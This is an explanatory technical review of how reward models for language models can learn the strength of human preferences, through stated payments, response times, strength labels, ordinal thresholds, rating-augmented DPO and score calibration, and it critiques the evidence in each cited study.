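A payment measures only the difference between two responses, so the prompt offset remains unknown. For example, someone might pay $50 to replace a terrible answer with a bad one. Payments can therefore provide the common unit needed for trade-offs between prompts, but not the common zero needed for a cutoff.

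Whitfill and Slocum also adapt DPO to use payments, and call the result Cardinal Direct Preference Optimization (CDPO). If h again stands for the log change in the odds of the better response over the worse one, the CDPO loss is

(β · h − w)².

IPO gives every pair the same target, while CDPO gives each pair its own, h = w / β, where w is the payment. At β = 0.1, the target for a payment of 0.1 is to multiply the odds by 2.7, and the target for a payment of 1 is to multiply them by about 22,000. Because the targets depend on the unit of payment, Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the payments to have the same standard deviation as Bradley-Terry gaps.

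Training a reward model on accurate payments for every pair, then maximising its average reward, provably always finds the developer's favourite feasible model. This avoids the impossibility theorem for ordinal data but requires assumptions about money.

### 25,000 stated payments

Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains more than 25,000 judgments of responses from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's dialogues. The five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, earned about $15 an hour. They said informally that entering an amount made each judgment take 6% to 10% longer. At that wage, labels that would otherwise take an hour cost about $0.90 to $1.50 more.

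The evidence on reliability is thin. Each training example has one labeler, and on a small separate set, the labelers agreed about 67% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum don't report how closely the labelers' amounts matched. The researchers sometimes asked people to value improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1, so some labels aren't payments.

The amounts look sensible in two examples. One labeler assigned 6.34 to replacing a spreadsheet error message with a real answer about data structures. In another judgment, a slightly more formal and informative explanation of the nuclear family received 0.13.

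Whitfill and Slocum offer two further checks. In the first, they find that the payments cluster more tightly around the centre than they would under a logistic curve, and they take this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. This doesn't follow, because the model assumes a logistic curve only for the noise in judgments of one pair and places no restriction on how gaps vary from pair to pair.

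In the other check, CDPO predicted payments on held-out pairs with 56% less squared error than DPO, which was trained only on which response was better. This suggests that payments contain information that the choices lack, but the percentage is hard to interpret. If the DPO gaps had the same average and spread as the payments but were unrelated to them, predicting the average payment for every pair would halve the error. A correlation between predicted and stated payments would be more informative.

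### Do payments pick better models?

In the most direct test, Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers to choose between whole models. They built each pair of models to differ on only three prompts, so a labeler could judge every difference. The labeler compared the responses to each prompt, stated payments, and then said which model was better overall. DPO and CDPO each produced a mixture of the two models, and a method succeeded if its mixture put more weight on a model the labeler considered at least as good as the other.

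With three prompts, DPO favours the model that wins two of them, while CDPO favours the one with the larger total payment. Under CDPO, one improvement worth $5 can therefore outweigh two worth $1 each. CDPO succeeded in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%.

The methods chose differently in only 48 cases. CDPO succeeded in 92% of these and DPO in 33%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because both methods count as successful when the labeler is indifferent. These figures imply that CDPO alone succeeded in 32 cases, DPO alone in 4, and both in the 12 where the labeler was indifferent.

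This is good evidence that one person's stated payments help predict that person's overall choice, but it doesn't show that payments from different people can be combined. Labelers may have remembered their payments and added them up when judging the models. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after seeing promising results, so the reported advantage is probably somewhat too large.

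In a second experiment, a reward model supplied the labels. CDPO received the exact gap between two responses' scores, while DPO received only the sign of that gap. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with each method, and CDPO achieved 50% more reward. It did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000, and its advantage was largest on pairs with large gaps.

Whitfill and Slocum conclude that CDPO would be better even with a tenth as much data, but the step counts support this only down to a seventh as much, and only when the labels are perfect. The reward model that supplied the gaps also defined success, so the experiment shows how useful accurate magnitudes could be if people were able to provide them.

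The third experiment repeated the training with the human payments:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, where the responses differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, where they differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
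| Arena-Hard win rate against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better on the pairs that mattered more and worse on style, as intended. But neither method predicted preferences much better than chance overall, and both models lost more than nine in ten of their Arena-Hard comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum report a 55% increase in wins, which is a gain of 2.1 percentage points, and they give no uncertainty interval. The two models scored nearly the same on three tests of knowledge and reasoning.

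The results also depended heavily on β. At 0.01, CDPO favoured the preferred response 65% of the time and DPO 50%. At 0.25, both did so only 34% of the time, well below chance, and Whitfill and Slocum don't explain why.

CDPO differs from DPO in using a squared-error loss as well as payments. Comparing it with IPO, which uses a squared error but no payments, would have helped to separate the two effects. Without this comparison, the experiment gives weak evidence that payments improve a trained chatbot.

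### What has to be true of the money

The labelers never paid the amounts they named, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research finding that real and hypothetical payments are usually not very different. Overstating every amount by the same factor would do no harm, because it wouldn't change which model is best. It would be a problem if people exaggerated the value of some improvements more than others, for example by naming large sums for safety because it sounds responsible.

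The proof also assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to the person paying. This is reasonable for small amounts, but less so for $50,000 to prevent a poisoning. A dollar's worth also often differs between people, so a rich labeler may offer more than a poor one for an improvement they value equally.

To correct for this, Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's payments by their standard deviation. They justify this with the theorem that rewards can be multiplied by any positive constant. But the theorem requires the constant to be the same for all prompts, and theirs differs between labelers. Suppose one labeler judges medical answers and offers $10 and $20, while another judges poems and offers $1 and $2. The standard deviations are $5 and $0.50, so both sets become 2 and 4, and the tenfold difference between medicine and poetry disappears. Giving labelers random samples of the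 same prompts would largely avoid this, though the division would still erase any real difference in how much the labelers care.

Labelers also report what an answer is worth to them, which may differ from its worth to the developer or to others. A user might pay a lot for instructions that would harm someone else. The theorem applies to these payments only if labelers answer on the developer's behalf.

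### What response times can add

A team might instead infer the strength of a preference from how quickly people choose. The usual theory is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence for each option and chooses when the total reaches a threshold. A large difference in value pushes the total to the threshold quickly, so strong preferences produce fast choices.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a version of this model that predicts the same S-shaped choice rates as Bradley-Terry. Score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. With the threshold set to 1, the model implies

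gap = average choice / average decision time.

Response times help most when choices are nearly unanimous. At a gap of 3, people choose A about 99.75% of the time and take 0.33 units of time on average. At a gap of 5, they choose A 99.995% of the time and take 0.20 units. Distinguishing the two gaps by choices alone would take thousands of judgments, but the drop in decision time is easy to see. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for rewards that are linear in known features, the error from learning on choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the true rewards. Adding response times removes the exponential growth.

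*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies the same theory to people whose preferences differ from those seen in training. It proves that choices alone are not always enough to adapt to these people, but choices combined with response times are enough.

These results depend on the theory of how people decide. Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on synthetic and partly synthetic data, but real response times for text include reading, which can take much longer than deciding. The threshold of evidence people need before choosing also varies. Someone who waits for twice as much evidence gets a measured gap half as large, so gaps measured from hurried and careful judges are still in different units.

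Even with better timing, a faster response would not necessarily mean that the difference matters more. A reader may reject a misspelling at a glance but take minutes to check a dose, which matters far more.

### Ranking comparisons by strength

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid most of the assumptions about timing by using only the order of the response times, and only among similar comparisons. The method works as follows:

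1. Group comparisons whose strength signals should be comparable, such as those made by one annotator.
2. Within each group, rank the comparisons from the strongest signal to the weakest. With response times, the fastest choice comes first.
3. Add an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the bottom.
4. Train the reward model so that its gaps make this ranking likely.

If the gaps in ranked order are s₁, s₂ and so on, ending with the imaginary zero, the probability of the ranking is the product of

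exp(sⱼ) / (exp(sⱼ) + exp(sⱼ₊₁) + …)

over all positions j. Suppose a group has two comparisons. If the faster one has a gap of 2 and the slower one a gap of 1, the observed ranking has a probability of 49%. Swapping the gaps lowers it to 22%, so training favours a larger gap for the faster choice. The imaginary comparison keeps the preferred response ahead in each pair. With only one comparison in a group, the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

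A group can include different prompts, so the ranking can show that the gap between two answers to a medical question should be larger than the gap between two poems. Ordinary comparisons within each prompt can't show this. However, the method assumes that the signal tracks importance.

### How much strength does ordinary training learn?

Kaufmann and colleagues argue that ordinary training already captures some strength of preference. Bradley-Terry training rewards accurate choice probabilities, which depend on the gaps in utility between responses, and a smooth network gives similar responses similar scores. To measure how much strength of preference a model learns, they propose the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC), which correlates the absolute gaps between learned scores with the absolute gaps between true utilities across random pairs of items. A PDC of 1 means that the learned gaps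 increase linearly with the true ones. Adding a constant to the scores or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change the PDC. Reversing every preference doesn't change it either, so the researchers also report accuracy.

They trained small networks on 50 comparisons each, using artificial items with known utilities. Five simulated annotators worked at different speeds, and all the response times were simulated:

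| Simulated choices | PDC, Bradley-Terry | PDC, ResponseRank | Accuracy, Bradley-Terry | Accuracy, ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without errors | 0.53 | 0.67 | 77.7% | 82.1% |
| With Bradley-Terry errors | 0.53 | 0.68 | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| From a drift-diffusion model | 0.50 | 0.56 | 76.3% | 77.7% |

ResponseRank matched the Bradley-Terry model's results with 61% to 83% of the data. Shuffling the response times lowered its PDC to between 0.23 and 0.27, so the gains came from the timing information.

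The Bradley-Terry model reached 0.53 even when the simulated annotators made no errors, so its gaps must have come from generalising across items rather than from how often they changed their minds.

Correct order alone can produce a high PDC, although Kaufmann and colleagues interpret any value clearly above zero as evidence that a model has learned about sizes. If the true utilities are 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the learned scores are their cubes, 0, 1, 8 and 27, the PDC is 0.66. The gap between the best and worst items is the largest in both cases because the other items lie between them. The Bradley-Terry results therefore don't show that ordinary training learns much beyond a good ranking. The comparison between methods is more informative, although ResponseRank also ranked items more accurately, which could account for some of its higher PDC.

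The measure also needs true utilities, which nobody has for real responses. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest substituting a Bradley-Terry model trained on a much larger dataset. This would test whether a method extracts the same gaps from less data, but not whether those gaps measure strength of preference.

### Agreement works better than timing

The researchers then trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on MultiPref, a dataset with four real annotations for each of 10,461 pairs of responses. Each training pair used the choice of one randomly selected annotator. They tested several strength signals on RewardBench 2, which mainly checks whether a reward model scores good responses above bad ones:

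| Strength signal | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
| Random | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Stated strength, "slight" or "clear" | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |

Response times did no better than random rankings. The recorded times included the work of explaining choices and judging several qualities separately. They correlated at 0.47 with text length but only at −0.08 with agreement among annotators, even when the researchers compared each annotator's times separately. A simpler task might give more useful timings.

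Using annotator agreement helped, and matched the Bradley-Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. But each pair had four annotations, so labeling 70% of the pairs took 2.8 times as many annotations as labeling every pair once.

The agreement signal also combined votes with stated strength, counting a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5. Three clear votes for A and one slight vote for B give (3 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.625. If all four annotators clearly prefer the correct spelling and clearly reject the dangerous dose, both pairs get the maximum of 1. Agreement may therefore have helped by identifying unreliable labels rather than important improvements. The Ties category of RewardBench 2 does test the size of gaps, by checking whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among equally correct ones. Agreement raised scores in this category, which Kaufmann and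 colleagues take as a sign of better-calibrated reward models. But the category compares answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't test whether gaps are larger where an improvement matters more.

Policies trained with ResponseRank often did better in simulated control tasks too, but the strength signals there came from the true rewards, and many of the differences were within the margin of error.

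### Other questions people could answer

Teams can also ask about strength without using money or timing:

| Question | What the answers determine | Work for the labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Is A slightly or clearly better? | A rough order of gaps for one person | One extra choice |
| Would you take a sure improvement or a gamble on a larger one? | Ratios of gaps, including attitudes to risk | Several questions per ratio |
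| Which of two improvements matters more? | The order of gaps across prompts, and their ratios if the options are varied enough | Reading two prompts and four responses |

Graded preferences are the easiest to collect. They don't establish how many slight improvements equal a clear one, and a labeler may call an answer "clearly better" relative to what seems possible on that prompt. In MultiPref, using stated strength raised the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. The test may understate the value of stated strength, because a third of the comparisons were not paired with one of a different strength and so added no strength information. A slider allows finer answers, but people may still use its scale differently from one prompt to the next.

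Gambles that involve two prompts can measure how much an improvement on one is worth relative to an improvement on the other. Suppose a person is indifferent between a better poem for certain and a 20% chance of a better medical answer. If the person maximises expected utility, the medical improvement is worth 1 / 0.2 = 5 times as much. Four yes-or-no questions, each halving the range of possible probabilities, would narrow the point of indifference to a range about six percentage points wide. An improvement worth a thousand times as much would require a gamble with a 0.1% chance, and people judge such small probabilities poorly.

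Of the three kinds of question, only gambles reveal attitudes to risk. For example, a labeler might pay $9 to replace a broken program with a small patch and $1 more for a successful rewrite. Treating those payments as utilities implies that the labeler would risk the rewrite at any chance of success above 90%, but the labeler might want better odds. Whitfill and Slocum suggest gambles for future work but have no data on how reliably labelers would answer them.

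Asking people to compare improvements most directly addresses the disagreement between the clinic and the magazine. A labeler sees a worse and a better medical answer, and a worse and a better poem, and says which improvement matters more. One such judgment distinguishes the two developers, even though they gave identical answers to every ordinary comparison.

Many such answers together can reveal the relative sizes of the gaps as well as their order. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 theorem by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet, which shows that the order of utility differences can determine utilities up to an arbitrary zero and unit if the options are varied enough to provide equal steps. For example, suppose five successive revisions of a poem are equally large improvements. If the medical improvement matters exactly as much as all five together, it matters five times as much as one revision.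 In practice, a few coarse questions might be enough, such as whether one improvement is at least three times as important as another. The results on voting with a few added questions suggest this.

Kaufmann and colleagues describe two related methods but give no figures on how consistently people answer. In one, people sort items into tiers such as good, acceptable and dangerous, then state how large the gaps between tiers are. In the other, DistQ, people see two comparisons, pick the one that is easier to judge, and judge only that one. The wording of that choice matters because an obvious misspelling is easier to judge than a subtle error in a dose, which can be more serious.

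## Can training or calibration put scores on a meaningful scale?

Many preference datasets record roughly how much better one response is than another. Labelers mark a response as slightly better, better or much better, or they rate each response from 0 to 4. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss uses only which response won. Other losses also use the size of the preference, but each has to convert words or ratings into points on the reward model's scale, and that conversion determines what the scores mean.

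### Margins, weights and soft labels

The simplest methods attach a number to each strength label by hand. Write gap for the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and m or p for the number attached to the label:

| Method | Loss for one comparison |
|---|---|
| Margin | −log sigmoid(gap − m) |
| Scaled | −m · log sigmoid(gap) |
| Soft label | −p · log sigmoid(gap) − (1 − p) · log sigmoid(−gap) |

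*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for Llama 2, corresponding to ratings from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better".

A margin widens the fitted gap. Suppose 90% of labelers call A much better than B and 10% call B much better than A. The ordinary loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, which corresponds to a 90% choice rate. With m = 3, the loss is lowest at a gap of 5.1, which would correspond to a choice rate of 99.4%. The gap no longer predicts how often labelers prefer A, because the engineer's margin has added the extra points.

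In the scaled loss, the same labels all have a weight of 3, so the weights cancel and the best gap stays at 2.2. The weights matter when labels of different strengths conflict. If 60% of people call A slightly better (m = 1) and 40% call B much better (m = 3), B gets 1.2 weighted votes against 0.6 for A, and the best gap is 0.7 in B's favour. Favouring B is right in the earlier example, where a mild majority outvoted a passionate minority. But the labels give no evidence that a strong preference is worth three mild ones.

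Soft labels give every comparison a finite target for the score gap. Typical values of p are 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, and the score gaps that minimize the loss are then 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. An engineer who picks these values makes the gap for the strongest label nearly five times the gap for the weakest.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Reward models can also learn from ratings by regression, which minimises (score − rating)². This determines score levels as well as gaps, but it treats the step from a rating of 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4.

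Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared regression with Bradley-Terry training on the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated both responses to a prompt, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The team trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each kind of label and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

| Loss | Started from the language model | Started from the regression model |
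|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% | – |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The best result came from training on ratings first and on comparisons second. Extrapolating the second stage's change to the weights raised the score to 94.1%. Ratings and comparisons contain different information, since annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose helpfulness ratings were equal. However, the differences between losses are small, and the team chose its checkpoints by their RewardBench scores. Models trained using DPO with the ordinary, margin and scaled losses scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, which is too close to tell them apart.

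Wang and colleagues explain the scaled loss's advantage with a pair that annotators labeled 3 but the model separates by only 1 point. The margin loss on this pair is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. They suggest that a loss as high as 2.13 could push the model away from a correct prediction. On that pair, however, the margin loss can only widen the gap, so any harm would have to come through other pairs scored with the same weights.

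The scores of the model that ranked best were no longer on the rating scale. They ran from −33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench, and a response scoring −15 was as likely to be chosen as rejected. The regression model's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful and 3 mostly helpful. Wang and colleagues call these scores "well-calibrated" for that reason and recommend regression for filtering with a fixed cutoff. However, calibration also requires that responses scoring about 3 have an average human rating of about 3. Staying in range doesn't show this, since a model that gave every response a 2 would also stay in range.

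The strength labels also don't measure how serious an error is. The guidelines tell annotators to choose "much better" when one answer is correct and the other is not. A wrong date in a trivia answer and a dangerous dose in a medical answer therefore get the same label, and no loss function can recover the difference in importance from that label.

### Learning the thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues let the data determine where one strength label ends and the next begins. They use ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Take five labels, from "B much better" to "A much better". The model places four thresholds on the line of possible gaps, and the probability of a label at or below category k is

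sigmoid(tₖ − gap),

where tₖ is the threshold above that category and the gap is A's score minus B's. The probability of a single label is the difference between two neighbouring values. With thresholds at −2.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5, the probabilities are:

| Gap | B much better | B slightly better | About equal | A slightly better | A much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 30% | 24% | 30% | 8% |
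| 1 | 3% | 15% | 20% | 44% | 18% |
| 3 | 0% | 3% | 5% | 30% | 62% |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the annotator's label. For the label "A much better", the loss is 1.70 at a gap of 1 and 0.47 at a gap of 3, so training widens the gap. Training also moves the thresholds. If annotators rarely say "much better", the outer thresholds move outwards, and the label then indicates a larger gap.

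Every prompt shares the same thresholds, so training favors a larger score gap for a pair labeled "much better" than for one labeled "slightly better", even when the pairs come from different prompts. This could give scores a common unit across prompts if annotators use the labels the same way for medicine and for poetry. Adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores still doesn't change the loss, because the loss depends only on score gaps within each prompt.

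The size of one point on the score scale depends partly on how strongly training penalizes large thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model can fit every training label, there is no finite best fit, because multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number greater than 1 always lowers the loss. They add a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. The thresholds kept growing during training with λ = 0, but settled with λ = 0.1 or 1. Score gaps can therefore be compared within one reward model but not between two.

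One of their headline results depends on the arbitrary unit of each model's scores. When an ordinary Bradley-Terry model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, the scores differed by 3.83 points on average, compared with 0.50 for the ordinal model. They describe this as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors, but multiplying the ordinal model's scores by 7.6 would remove the difference without changing any rankings. A fair comparison would divide each model's errors by its typical gap between scores. The fall in the number of errors, from 433 to 282, doesn't depend on the unit.

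The method has a modest advantage on ranking benchmarks. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on two datasets and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench. The version with symmetric thresholds beat all three alternatives (the margin, scaled and soft-label losses) in seven of the twelve comparisons.

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether score gaps predict preference strength, which few other papers do. On 448 new HelpSteer2 pairs with seven possible labels, the ordinal model predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. On HelpSteer3, a later dataset, the figures were about 55% and 85%. They then froze reward models trained with older losses and fitted thresholds to their score gaps. The best of these models predicted the exact label 16.1% of the time and came within one level 48.7% of the time. They conclude that fitting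 thresholds afterwards can't replace joint training.

That conclusion is too strong. The frozen models did worse than answering "about equal" every time, which would be exactly right for about 22% of pairs and within one level for about 55%, based on the label frequencies Wang and colleagues report for the dataset. The models probably did badly because the thresholds came from the same pairs used to train the reward models, where gaps are wider than on new pairs. The margin model's accuracy within one level fell from 77.8% on those pairs to 48.7% on new ones. Thresholds fitted to held-out pairs would make a fairer test.

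### Learning a distribution over ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives scores fixed end points. Its Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model (OPRM) asks a language model to rate a response from 1 to 9 and reads off the probability of each digit. The response's score is the average rating under these probabilities. For a comparison, the loss is

−log P(chosen response's rating > rejected response's rating),

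with the two ratings drawn independently. If the chosen response is equally likely to get a 6 or an 8, and the rejected one a 5 or a 7, the chosen one wins with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and the loss is 0.29.

Fixing the end points of a scale doesn't give the numbers between them meaning. The paper proves that raising the winner's rating or lowering the loser's never increases this loss, so for a single pair, the best fit is a 9 for the winner and a 1 for the loser, even if both answers are excellent.

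Region Flooding Tuning adds quality labels to prevent this. Bad responses should be rated 1 to 3, normal ones 4 to 6 and good ones 7 to 9. When two good responses are compared, the loss favors ratings between 7 and 9 for both, with the winner's higher. When the labels differ, enforcing the ranges strictly would mean that separating the ratings further no longer reduced the loss once each was in its range, so the method widens the allowed region to let a higher rating for the winner and a lower one for the loser still reduce it.

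Experts picked 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses to test whether OPRM's ratings track absolute quality. The 32-billion-parameter model generally rated the good responses above 5 and the bad ones below 5, even without quality labels. With the labels, it rated the good responses between 7 and 9 and the bad ones between 1 and 3. Clear cases are the easiest to rate, so this test doesn't show whether a response rated 6 is reliably better than one rated 4.

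A calibration test on RewardBench grouped the ratings into the same three tiers and compared the model's confidence with how often it chose the right tier. The average error was 26.7% for the untrained language model, 10.6% for OPRM and 5.2% with quality labels. GPT-4o helped produce both the training labels and the test labels, so part of the improvement may be agreement with GPT-4o.

Better score levels didn't always improve rankings. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the quality labels lowered RewardBench accuracy from 91.3% to 88.9% but raised accuracy on a benchmark of checkable answers from 66.1% to 67.3%. The researchers also tried a scale from 0 to 9 on which a 6 meant good instead of normal. Average benchmark accuracy changed by only 0.1 points, even though a cutoff at 6 would mean something different on each scale.

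### Two outputs from one network

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, keep comparisons and ratings apart but train one network on both. Two final layers read the same representation. One produces a comparison score and the other a rating for each of several qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. The loss is

−log sigmoid(gap) + Σ (predicted rating − human rating)²,

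where the sum runs over the qualities. The comparisons and the ratings can come from different prompts, which matters because ratings are scarcer.

With joint training, both outputs ranked responses more accurately. With Mistral-7B, 40,000 comparisons and the HelpSteer2 ratings, the average predicted rating was higher for the better response in 79.9% of RewardBench pairs, compared with 66.0% for a model trained on ratings alone. With the smaller gemma-2b-it, the comparison score's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.0%. In reinforcement learning and best-of-n, the responses that the joint model favoured kept getting higher scores from a larger reward model, while the scores for several other methods levelled off or declined.

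These tests measure ranking and resistance to exploitation, not whether a predicted 3 corresponds to a human 3. Averaging the ratings also assumes that a point of verbosity counts as much as a point of correctness. One version then averages the mean rating with the comparison score, which assumes that the two share a unit. Suppose response A has a comparison score of 2 and a mean rating of 2, while B has 0 and 3.5. A wins by 2 to 1.75. If noisier labelers had halved the comparison gap, giving A a score of 1, B would win by 1.75 to 1.5.

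Zhang and colleagues prove that the mean rating is at least c times the comparison score minus a constant ε. They correctly infer that a higher comparison score raises this lower bound, but the mean rating itself can still be lower. For example, with c = 1 and ε = 1, comparison scores of 3 and 2 guarantee mean ratings of at least 2 and 1, but the actual mean ratings could be 2 and 4.

### What happens when rating gaps are wrong?

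Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add ratings to DPO. Let h again be the log change in the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, and let g be the difference between their ratings. Their RDPO loss is

−log sigmoid(β · h − (β / β₁) · g).

This is a margin loss in which the margin is proportional to the rating gap. A smaller β₁ expresses more trust in the ratings. With unlimited comparisons, the loss is lowest when

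h = (true gap) / β + g / β₁.

An error in the ratings therefore directly affects the policy, and more comparisons can't remove it. Suppose A is truly 1 point better but the ratings put B ahead by 1. With β and β₁ both at 0.1, h = 10 − 10 = 0, so training doesn't change the odds. If β₁ is raised to 1, h = 10 − 1 = 9, and the error has little effect.

A second method, ML-RDPO, adds the two sources of information as separate terms:

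−log sigmoid(β · h) + (g − β · h)² / (2V).

The second term is the squared error that Whitfill and Slocum use for stated payments. V is the assumed variance of the errors in the ratings, so a large V means little trust. For a single comparison, the best value of β · h is:

| Rating gap | V = 1 | V = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, in favour of the chosen response | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 2, in favour of the rejected response | −1.2 | 0.9 |

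When V is 1, a wrong rating overrules the annotator's choice. When V is 10, the choice prevails.

The known error bounds for DPO include a term that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. Viano and colleagues prove that accurate rating gaps remove this term. Their guarantees tolerate some noise, which they measure as the average squared difference between the rating gaps and the true gaps. This average can be small even when a few errors are large, and one of those errors may be on a pair about a dangerous dose. An error of 10 points on one pair in a thousand adds 0.1 to the average, the same as an error of about 0.3 on every pair.

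The theory also assumes that ratings approximate the annotator's Bradley-Terry reward, so one rating point must equal one unit of log-odds. RDPO can convert from a different unit through β₁. ML-RDPO has no such conversion, so replacing a 0-to-4 scale with a 0-to-100 scale would make its targets 25 times as large.

In experiments with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, RDPO and ML-RDPO had the highest average win rates, ahead of methods that use only rankings or only ratings. Viano and colleagues chose β₁ and V by trying five values of each on one model, so they used benchmark results to decide how much to rely on the ratings, rather than measuring how accurate the ratings were.

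### Correcting scores after training

Engineers can also correct the reward model's output without retraining it. Temperature scaling divides every gap between scores by one number, T, chosen to give the best predictions on held-out comparisons. If pairs with a gap of 4.6 split 90 to 10 instead of the predicted 99 to 1, the gap should be 2.2, so T is 4.6 / 2.2, or about 2.1. Dividing by T changes the unit but keeps the ratios between gaps.

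Isotonic regression can fit any increasing step function, so it can correct a curve of the wrong shape. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes the algorithm as pooling neighbouring groups whenever their success rates are out of order. If four equal groups of pairs, sorted by gap, have win rates of 55%, 70%, 65% and 90%, the middle two both become 67.5%. In *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which predicts rewards for robots from camera images, the average calibration error was 4.3% with temperature scaling and 0.1% with isotonic regression.

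Calibration can improve probabilities without producing a better scale. Suppose A is 1 point ahead of B and B is 1 point ahead of C, and isotonic regression maps a gap of 1 to 60% and a gap of 2 to 90%. In log-odds, the corrected gaps are 0.4 between A and B, 0.4 between B and C, and 2.2 between A and C. The first two should add up to the third but don't, so no set of scores for A, B and C fits the corrected probabilities. Temperature scaling avoids this because it divides all three gaps by the same number.

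The correction also depends on the labels used to fit it. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) studied image and language classifiers whose examples had labels from many people. In all nine settings, temperatures fitted to a single label per example were too low to match the spread of human opinion, by factors of 1.26 to 3.48. For a two-way choice, dividing the log-odds by a further 3.48 would turn a prediction of 99% into 79%.

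No single increasing map can repair prompt offsets. Take the medical answers that scored 5.0 and 3.9 and the poems that scored −2.0 and −3.1, and suppose people rate them as follows:

| Response | Score | Human rating | Best increasing map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse poem | −3.1 | 3 | 3 |
| Better poem | −2.0 | 4 | 3 |
| Worse medical answer | 3.9 | 2 | 3 |
| Better medical answer | 5.0 | 3 | 3 |

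An increasing map can't put the better poem above the worse medical answer, so its best fit gives all four responses a 3. That corrects neither prompt's level and erases the correct order within each prompt. A separate map for each prompt would fit perfectly, because a score gap of 1.1 points equals one rating point on both prompts, but it would need ratings for every prompt. The usual substitutes are to subtract a reference response's score or to train on each prompt's average rating.

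*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes the same objection to a single global map and suggests separate calibration data for different kinds of prompt. This would correct the average difference between coding and creative writing, but not differences between two coding questions. The guide adds that the map goes out of date during reinforcement learning, because the policy starts to produce responses unlike those used to fit the map.

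Calibration to choice rates also can't correct for differences between hurried and careful judges. Their score gaps differ for the same improvement, but each gap correctly predicts that judge's choices, so there is no error to fix.

### How to test a scale

Pairwise accuracy, the standard measure for reward models, can't detect any of these problems. Someone could add seven points to every poem's score and multiply every medical gap by ten, and accuracy would stay exactly the same. The right test depends on how engineers will use the scores:

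| Use of the scores | Held-out check | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Predict how often people choose A over B | Compare sigmoid(gap) with repeated judgments of new pairs | *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, with one recorded preference per pair |
| Say how much better A is than B | Predict strength labels or payments for new pairs | Afsharrad and colleagues, with strength labels |
| Accept or reject a response at a cutoff | Compare scores with average human ratings, separately for each kind of prompt | *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, with three quality tiers |
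| Add gains and losses across prompts or objectives | Ask people to choose between whole bundles of responses | Whitfill and Slocum, with three prompts per bundle |

To calibrate score gaps, *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fits a temperature for each reward model on 11,026 pairs, then measures the error of the predicted probabilities on 11,535 pairs with different prompts. Separate prompts matter because reward models often have wider gaps on pairs they have already seen.

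A calibration test has to check each kind of prompt separately. Suppose medical answers that score 3 have an average human rating of 2, and poems that score 3 have an average rating of 4. If a test pools equal numbers of each, the average rating is 3 and the scores look perfectly calibrated. A cutoff at 3 would still accept poor medical answers and reject good poems.

Sums of score gaps need the most demanding check. It should use bundles of comparisons in which one side has the larger total gap but the other wins more comparisons, because a method that only counts wins would do just as well on other bundles. People should choose between the bundles before they give any preference strengths or payment amounts, the reverse of the order Whitfill and Slocum used.
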